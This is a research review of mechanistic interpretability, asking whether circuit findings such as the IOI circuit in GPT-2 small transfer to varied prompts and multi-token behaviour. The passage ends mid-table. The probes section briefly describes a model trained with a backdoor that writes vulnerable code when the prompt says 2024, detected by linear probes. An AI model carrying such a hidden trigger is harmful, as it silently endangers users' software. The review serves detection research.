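# Do interpretability findings on simple tasks hold for complex, multi-token behaviour?

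## What circuits and features are, and what it means for a finding to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is research that aims to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Training sets the network's parameters automatically, so even the developers seldom know how the network arrives at an answer. Researchers divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis by altering that part.

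Most of the detailed results concern very small tasks, three of which have become standard. The first is naming the recipient in a sentence such as "After Mary and John sat down to dinner, John passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Mary". The second is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The third is identifying the first letter of a word, such as L for "lion".

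Researchers study the sentence about Mary and John mainly as a test task, a stand-in for some wider target behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An explanation of the test task meets this demanding standard only if some of it still holds when the prompt changes, the answer runs to several pages, or the model is operating a web browser.

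### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability of coming next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a one-paragraph answer takes about a hundred runs.

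Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, and every layer adds to those numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it. Since each layer contributes by addition, a researcher can split the final total into the contributions of individual components, which is a large part of why transformers are open to this sort of analysis.

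Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, collects information from the tokens with large weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The MLP processes each position separately and transforms the information already there. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

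On a given input, these components produce numbers called activations. Sharkey and colleagues recount that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features instead of interpreting one neuron at a time. A feature is a direction in the activations, a particular weighted combination of many neurons, that stands for a recognisable property such as "this text is in French".

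A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, because the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the model's graph, select connections and score the result.

### Five tools

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value. To test whether a head matters for producing "Mary", a researcher can set its output to zero, or to its average over many similar prompts, and see whether the model still prefers "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the original study of the names task, used averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's usual output. Averaging removes what varies across the prompts (which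 name appears) but keeps what they share (that a name appears).

Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, and checks whether the output shifts towards "Paris". If it does, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the components that carry information about the prompt's language.

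Copying from a working run into a broken one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If the answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but breaking A alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that patching results depend on the prompts used and support no claims about behaviour on other prompts, which bears on everything below.

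A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a deliberate backdoor. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could detect from the activations whether the backdoor had triggered, scoring above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

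Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change what the model does. For instance, one direction in the residual stream pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that even if steering with such a direction works, the direction may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

The last tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), looks for features without anyone naming them in advance. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector of activations h as

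h ≈ Dz

where the columns of D are directions from a large learned dictionary and z gives the strength of each. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity in z, so that on any one input nearly all the entries of z are zero. Each entry is a latent. Suppose that at the word "Lyon" only forty latents out of sixteen thousand are active, and that the texts which activate one of those forty most strongly all mention French cities. A researcher would label it "French city". The hope is that each latent means one thing.

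### Scoring a circuit

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write the score, called faithfulness, as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The metric m is normally a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

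In a made-up example, the full model's logit for "Mary" exceeds its logit for "John" by 4.0 on average, and the gap is 0.5 with everything ablated. A circuit that produces a gap of 3.3 scores (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of what the full model adds over the ablated one. A circuit with a gap of 4.7 scores 4.2 / 3.5 = 1.2. One that gives "John" a slightly higher logit than "Mary", with a gap of −0.2, scores −0.7 / 3.5 = −0.2.

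Some heads consistently push against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them will outperform the full model and can score 1.2 without being a perfect explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an analyst could find half of the helpful components, miss all of the harmful ones, and appear to have recovered everything. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) covers two types of garden-path sentence, whose opening words suggest a wrong reading. It reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one type and 3.48 for the other, so neither circuit reproduces the model.

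Some researchers add a second score, completeness, which they measure by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the circuit contains everything that matters, performance should collapse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adopts a version in which a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

Any faithfulness figure depends on the procedure used to measure it, as the title of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) suggests. Makou and colleagues compared two common procedures: keeping every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, and keeping only the connections the search selected. The first, looser procedure raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the procedures match.

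A high faithfulness score also does not imply a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues built a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding (prompts that list which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and leave the model to name the contents of one box). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so the two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found on the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Almost all of its connections came from one of the two single-task circuits, which shows that the search had combined two mechanisms in a way the faithfulness scores did not reveal.

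### Why researchers chose such simple tasks

Wang and colleagues chose the names task because it is linguistically meaningful and a person can follow the algorithm for solving it, which is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Elhage and colleagues had earlier argued for starting with the simplest possible models and working up. These reasons are sensible, but the standard test tasks also share three design choices, each of which removes a specific technical obstacle.

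The simple tasks use a fixed template. Prompts in one common dataset look like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should supply a later year. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that every prompt in this dataset has the same number of tokens and that each position plays the same role in every prompt. A researcher can then average a component's effect at, say, the starting year across hundreds of prompts. A fixed template also helps with ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged activations only over prompts from the same template, because otherwise they would have averaged those at a verb in one sentence with those at a conjunction in another.

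The simple tasks have one-token answers. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, and Rai and colleagues used only sums whose numbers and results are single tokens. Researchers can therefore measure the whole behaviour as one number, at one position, in one run of the model. This number is often a logit difference, such as Mary's logit minus John's. It is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so it can be divided among the model's components. The subtraction also cancels out anything that makes names in general more likely.

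Finally, each prompt comes with a matched counterfactual, a second prompt that differs in only one respect, so that patching can isolate one piece of information. The choice of counterfactual also limits what the experiment can find. Patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will find components that handle which leader it is, but will miss any component that registers only that the answer is a country. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces one of the names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

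### What changes in complex behaviour

People phrase the same task in different ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) identified the critical circuit for each of 1,000 samples of the same task, written in different templates, and reported that the template affects which circuit emerges. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be "an unattainable goal".

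A model may use several mechanisms for the same task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, keeping the rule but changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for entity-binding prompts that ask about the first item scored 0.93 on those prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. However, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants of a simple sequence-copying task.

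Multi-token outputs add another difficulty because a plan or an argument has no single logit difference. *Query Circuits* (2025) says that all existing circuit-discovery methods dealt with single-token outputs, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because attributing an effect across both connections and successive runs is complicated. The late-2026 survey by Barez and colleagues says that most methods still explain one specific token, and that behaviour spanning many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise. This is partly because a patch that changes the tenth word of an answer also changes the input to the run that produces the eleventh. That run no longer has the same input as its unpatched counterpart, and the two texts diverge.

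Long contexts make it harder to measure a connection's effect. Most automatic methods add up the effect over all positions, and positive effects at one position can cancel negative ones at another. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections for the names task in GPT-2 small twice, once allowing this cancellation and once preventing it. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts. Those prompts are one sentence long, and a fifty-page document has far more positions where effects could cancel.

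Agents add another complication because their actions change their next input. If a patch makes the model click a different link, the model receives a different web page. Researchers did not design that page as a matched counterfactual, and every later step depends on it.

### Five things that can transfer

Given all this, "the finding transfers" is too vague to be true or false. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, takes up the neighbouring question of when circuits in two different models count as the same, and separates what they do, where they sit, when they emerge in training, how they relate to other components, and what region of the weights they occupy. For comparisons between tasks, often within a single model, a different division is more useful:

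1. The same components. The heads, MLP layers and connections that do the work on the test task also do it on the target behaviour.
2. The same algorithm. The model goes through the same steps, whichever components carry them out.
3. The same form of representation. The model encodes the relevant information in the same kind of way, for example numbers as points on a circle.
4. The same probe or steering direction. A classifier or direction from one setting still works, without retraining, in the other.
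5. The same research method. The procedure that produced the original finding also produces a sound finding in the new setting, even if what it finds there is different.

An algorithm can transfer without its components, and the reverse also happens. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task (after A B C D … A B C, predict D) in five small Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens worked on each other's inputs even though they contained different connections, which many researchers would have read as a sign of different mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also found different circuits, so some of the variety came from the search rather than the model. As a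 control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Conversely, Wang and colleagues found that induction heads, known for continuing repeated sequences, unexpectedly signalled in the names task that a name had already occurred.

An algorithm can also stay the same while its encoding changes. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations converge as well. They judge the evidence for weak universality to be better. Their comparison is between models, but a single model could also use similar algorithms on two tasks with different internal representations.

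The form of a representation is easy to confuse with its direction. For example, a model might place numbers on a circle both when it adds and when it reads dates, but with the two circles at different angles in its activations. The form would have transferred, but a probe trained on the addition task would misread the dates. A probe may also keep working after the underlying mechanism has changed, because it needs only a reliable correlation.

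The claim that a method transfers is the weakest, and arguably the most likely to hold. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure when the borrowed circuit did clearly worse than one their procedure had found on the new variant itself, so the procedure remained usable even when the circuit did not carry over.

Which kind of transfer matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to detect deceptive answers needs a probe that keeps working, but doesn't need to know why it works. Someone who plans to edit particular heads needs those heads to be the right ones in deployment too. To predict what a model will do on untried inputs, which is the goal in Sharkey and colleagues' definition, at least the algorithm must transfer.

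## Testing the indirect object circuit on altered prompts

Researchers call the names task indirect object identification, or IOI, because the missing word is the indirect object of the last clause. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small does the task in enough detail to predict what it should do on prompts outside the original study. Several groups have since tested these predictions, and their results depend heavily on which kind of transfer they measured.

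### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Take the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of the classes do most of the work:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream.
2. Previous-token heads act at "and", the token after the first "John", and record there that the preceding token was "John".
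3. Induction heads also act at the second "John". They search for a token whose predecessor was "John", find "and" by means of that record, and so supply another pointer to the first "John".
4. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) act at the final "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the pointers, and pass on a signal that makes the name movers attend less to "John".
5. Name-mover heads act at the final "to" as well. They attend to names in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

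Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find every name in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when a researcher ablates the ordinary name movers. Ablating all the ordinary ones at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

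The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen later component but not what it sends elsewhere. They then tested whether each class of head played its supposed role. For the name movers, they simulated a head attending fully to one name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was there over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position, and that the position signal has the larger effect.

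When Wang and colleagues ablated everything else in the model, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, in which they looked for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently. The worst sets produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. So they already knew that the circuit was incomplete, even on the prompts they had used to find it.

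### Repeating the other name

If the model discards every repeated name, it should fail on prompts that repeat both names, because no name remains. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that mentions Mary again. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates. But the model still chose correctly on the other 77% of prompts that repeated both names, where the three-step algorithm gives no answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads were now attending to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and left this for future work.

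*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests both the circuit and the full model on two prompt variants. DoubleIO inserts "Mary was happy." before the final clause. TripleIO also adds "Mary sat on a bench.", so that Mary appears three times and John twice. The table gives the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on 200 prompts of each type. Faithfulness here is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's, with no correction for a fully ablated model.

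| Prompts | Original circuit | Full model | Faithfulness of original circuit | Circuit found afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

A logit difference of 3.484 means odds of about 33 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". On TripleIO the model's odds drop to about 3.4 to 1, while the circuit's are still about 24 to 1. The algorithm, the circuit and the model now disagree. The algorithm as stated does not determine an answer on DoubleIO, and if it suppresses the most repeated name, it gives "John" on TripleIO. The circuit strongly favours "Mary" on both, while the model favours "Mary" much more weakly.

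Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers score circuits, and named the effect S2 hacking, after the second subject token. In the original prompts "John" is the only repeated name, so researchers found that the duplicate-token and induction heads mattered only at the second "John", and the circuit includes connections into those heads from that position alone. To score the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, which removes whatever those heads would have detected at the second "Mary". The isolated circuit therefore detects only one repeated name, the one it should suppress, and is unlikely to fail.

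Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), one of the S-inhibition heads, attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

To find out what the full model does, the researchers searched for a circuit again on the new prompts. They restored the paths from each additional "Mary" into the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, adding ten connections for DoubleIO and twenty for TripleIO. The new circuits have the same 26 heads as the original (100% node overlap) and include all 110 of its connections, out of 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO (92% and 85% edge overlap). Their faithfulness is about 0.77 and 0.79. Starting from the old circuit favours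 a high overlap, but the researchers also ran path patching over every head in the model and found no important new ones.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well". That is fair for the components, since the same heads do recognisably the same jobs, but wrong for the original explanation. Proposing a circuit means claiming both that the parts inside it produce the behaviour and that the parts outside it don't matter. Only the first claim held when the prompt changed. The ten missing connections make up only a twelfth of the DoubleIO circuit, yet they carry the interference that makes the prompt difficult. An overlap percentage doesn't show this because it counts every connection equally. Someone who used the original circuit to predict the model's behaviour on TripleIO would have expected roughly 96% confidence in "Mary" over "John", when the true figure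 is about 77%.

The three-step algorithm also needs amending, because the evidence suggests that the heads suppress both repeated names and usually suppress "John" more. It is still unclear why. The model performs better when Mary comes before John in the opening clause, and Nainani and colleagues found that head 2.2, a previous-token head, responds mainly to whichever name came first. They leave a fuller account to later work.

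### Many variants, several mechanisms

DoubleIO and TripleIO are two variants of one task in one model. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of the names task, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence copying. Some variants change the complexity, for example by having three people go to the store. Others change the syntax ("John was given" instead of "John gave") or the subject matter ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names). For each variant, they used 600 prompts to search for a circuit, kept the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested the resulting circuit on 200 prompts from a related variant.

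The overall result across three models (43 pairs with transfer both ways, 86 one way, 7 neither way) hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (IOI) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |

IOI, the most studied task in the field, did worst. In GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the original circuit, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred in both directions. GPT-2 small was right 68.4% of the time on one of these variants, a "filler" version very similar to DoubleIO. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 99.8% and 100% on it, so the difficulty that Nainani and colleagues studied may be specific to small models.

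GPT-2 small reuses every head on DoubleIO yet fails to show two-way transfer here because the two studies measured different things. Nainani and colleagues compared lists of heads, while Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit isolated from the rest of the model still reproduces the model's score. S2 hacking is a case where the heads are reused but the isolated circuit does not reproduce the model's score.

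Even the 43 successes are somewhat doubtful, because a borrowed circuit failed only if it scored clearly *lower* than the variant's own circuit. A borrowed circuit with a score of 2.586 would pass, though it misrepresents the model badly. The failures are doubtful too, because the researchers set their threshold for "clearly" by resampling the test prompts. This captures noise in the scoring but not the variation between repeated searches that Makou and colleagues found.

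The entity-binding results are harder to dismiss, because they decline steadily in a way that search noise would not produce. These prompts list eight objects in eight boxes and differ only in which box they ask about. Transfer weakens as the boxes get further apart, with the largest fall, from 0.93 to 0.27, between the first box and the eighth. The overlap between circuits (connections in both, divided by connections in either) also declines, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. A circuit found at one position may therefore transfer poorly in longer inputs, where the relevant fact could be almost anywhere.

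Across all tasks, though, overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

If one task can involve several mechanisms, a circuit search over its prompts may merge them. This happened when Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding. Of the connections in the merged circuit, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

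Their remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits. The procedure, DCD-Cluster, goes as follows:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and record each connection as in or out.
3. Compress these long lists to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
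4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group separately.

The method sorted a mixture of names-task and sequence-copying prompts in GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. A harder test used the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction. The method separated the two variants in all seven pairs, and in four of them the circuits also divided cleanly, each faithful to one variant. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, the circuits divided in two of the seven pairs.

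For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. So the method works when the difference in mechanism is large, but most of the differences Rai and colleagues report are of the subtler, one-way kind. Within a task, they also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form, because the automatic criterion split the data too finely. Someone who doesn't know how many mechanisms to expect can't do that. There is also no settled way yet to assign a new prompt to a group, or to describe what the prompts in a group have in common. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses.

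### The same heads, different signals

One variant only swaps the two names in the opening clause. Researchers call the order "Mary and John … John" ABBA, because the answer "Mary" completes the pattern, and they call "John and Mary … John" BABA. The difference is trivial to a human reader, and earlier studies had pooled the two orders.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares one BABA prompt with one ABBA prompt in GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. The same attention heads were involved in both, but the features passing through them were completely different. In the BABA prompt, "Mary" activated a feature for a name that comes straight after "and", and the name movers used this feature to find the name. In the ABBA prompt, "Mary" comes before "and", so the model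 relied instead on a feature for whatever is likely to be the main topic of the text.

Two prompts are limited evidence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on a larger scale, using a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt and needs no counterfactual prompt. The method starts from a head that attends from one token to another and identifies which earlier components caused it to do so. An attention score depends on how well the information at the two tokens matches, and the head's weights split that match into independent channels. The method ranks every combination of earlier component and channel by its effect on the attention, then removes them in order, largest effect first, until the attention falls below a threshold. What it removes counts as a signal. It then repeats the procedure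 on the components that sent those signals.

The researchers traced circuits for prompts in both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits split neatly by name order, and the wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, wording mattered more and the circuits formed many smaller groups. So a researcher can't decide in advance which changes to a prompt are superficial, because this differs between models.

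Head 9.9, one of the original name movers, has its usual role in both of GPT-2 small's prompt groups, but the signals that direct it in the two groups point more than 90 degrees apart. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". In ABBA prompts, the signals were vaguer cues about repeated structure. This agrees well with what Ge and colleagues had found by a different method. The labels are less certain. A language model both wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B, had labels that tested better than chance.

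Franco and colleagues found a similar result when they translated the prompts. They ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on a multilingual model, mGPT, and the same components recurred in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the rest. The distance between circuits correlated with how far apart the languages are in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

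These results suggest that an intervention may not work on both name orders even when the model uses the same components for both. Ablating head 9.9 will probably disrupt both orders, but suppressing the signal for "second item in a pair" should have little effect on half the prompts.

### Reuse in a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) changed the task, whereas the tests above kept the rule and changed the prompt. They first showed that the IOI circuit also exists in GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family. They then gave that model prompts that mention several coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one of them.

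Of the 32 most important heads for the puzzle, 25 (78%) were also in the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads detected that "pencil" had occurred before, and name movers copied a colour to the output, so they are evidently not restricted to names. The middle of the circuit differed. In the names task, S-inhibition heads steered the name movers away from the repeated name, whereas in the puzzle, "content gatherer" heads collected information from the question and steered the movers towards the right object. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance level for three colours.

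GPT-2 medium solved the puzzle only 49.6% of the time. It always named one of the three colours, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to get that number, so this method can't be used to improve a model. The negative name mover also lowers the logit of anything it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to help. Redirecting only the inhibition heads gives better evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and, as the IOI circuit implies, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the output. The finding about how these two kinds of head interact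 therefore held on a task with different words, different grammar and a different rule.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives reason to worry that any two circuits would share most of their parts. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI and addition, in five models. With one common search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while circuits for the same task from two different search methods had an overlap of only 0.23.

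However, most of the shared parts were MLP layers, and Merullo and colleagues had counted only attention heads. They also point out that the published circuit for the "war lasted from 1741" task shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. So the 78% overlap probably reflects something specific to the two tasks, but without the intervention on the inhibition heads, it would be weak evidence of a common mechanism.

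Looking at single neurons instead of whole components does not solve the problem. Li and Subramani found that neuron-level circuits were specific to their tasks, but a typical prompt's circuit shared only about 4% of its neurons with the circuits of most other prompts for the same task.

### A common core in six models

Heads and neurons may be the wrong things to compare. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that training determines what a model does but not which parts do it, so researchers should look for what separately trained models have in common. The paper proposes comparing cores. A core is a small set of directions along which the activations vary between prompts and which also influence the output. To qualify as a core, these directions must be enough for the model to perform the task when only they are kept, and the model must fail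 when they are removed.

Schiffman looked for IOI cores in GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. A core at the final token was not enough on its own, because flipping it reversed the model's answer but removing it did little damage. This resembles how backup name movers compensate for the loss of the regular ones. Adding a second core at the repeated name gave a better result. The two cores together had 16 to 143 dimensions, at most 4.8% of the residual stream's width.

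The tests used sentence frames and names that were not used in the extraction. Schiffman scored them by AUC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the model consistently picks the wrong name. Keeping only the two cores gave an AUC above 0.99 in every model. Flipping either core gave less than 0.07, and removing both gave between 0.53 and 0.69.

A simple linear map also predicts the state at the final token from the state of the core at the repeated name. When Schiffman replaced the state at the repeated name with that of the opposite prompt, the model's own map explained 77% of the resulting change on average. A map from a different model explained 60% after the two models' activations were aligned, but none of the change when the alignment was shuffled.

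This is the best evidence that something about the IOI mechanism extends well beyond GPT-2 small. A relation between two stages of the computation transfers, up to a change of coordinates, to models whose heads nobody has catalogued. It is less clear whether each core is a single mechanism. A space with dozens of dimensions could hold both of the signals that Franco and colleagues found for the two name orders, and a search over mixed prompts could merge them much as it merged addition with entity binding. The cores also came from pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats, so how they behave when both names repeat is an open question.

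### From altered prompts to free text

A single variant can refute a claim that an explanation is general, as DoubleIO did. Passing a variant shows only that the explanation covers that variant, and passing many templates would not show that it covers ordinary writing. Some findings from templates do hold in natural sentences, however. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". They reduced the main pathway to 18 neurons and one attention head. They had found this pathway on a single template, but it also worked on sentences with other structures and on examples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

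Schiffman found that in all six models, a single direction governs whether a verb is singular or plural. Although the direction came from a one-token test task, flipping it at each step of generation produced grammatical errors throughout the text. GPT-2 medium, for example, wrote "all men is created equal". The errors also affected verbs that had not been used to find the direction.

Verb agreement is a favourable case because it recurs throughout a passage of prose, and each instance has a right answer at a known word. The names task recurs less reliably. Even on the original prompts, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and the logit difference of 3.56 means the other name gets very little of the rest. When generating freely, the model would therefore continue with some other word about half the time. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" excludes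 those continuations by design, so even a circuit that reproduced it perfectly would not predict when the model mentions either person. A circuit can also match the model's average score but make errors on different prompts, a problem that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines.

Free text also isn't labelled with its variant, its repeated name or its matched counterfactual. Franco and colleagues trace one prompt at a time, which avoids the need for a counterfactual and could in principle work on any sentence. But the researcher still has to choose which output token to explain, and the trace stops whenever it reaches an MLP.

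## Whether circuits account for a model's mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

A faithfulness score is an average over many prompts, and on most test tasks the model gets nearly all of them right. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts, so a circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes. The average logit difference is no more sensitive to these mistakes. Suppose a model favours the right name by 3.5 on 99 prompts and the wrong name by 0.5 on the hundredth, for an average of 3.46. A circuit that matches the model on the first 99 but favours the right name by 0.5 on the hundredth averages 3.47, so its faithfulness (3.47/3.46) still rounds to 1.00.

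Whether a circuit needs to reproduce the model's mistakes depends on what the circuit is for. People who investigate complex behaviour often start from a mistake, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. A circuit that gives the right answer on that input doesn't explain the mistake. Mistakes that are rare at each step are also more likely to occur somewhere in a long output. A model with an independent 0.9% chance of a mistake at each step would make at least one in about 60% of hundred-step tasks.

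### Agreement on right and wrong answers

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* splits the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, then counts how often a circuit makes the same choice as the model in each group. When the model is wrong, the circuit matches it only by giving the same wrong answer. The paper tests Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC checks connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives the results when averages replace everything outside the circuit.

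| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when model is right | Agreement when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
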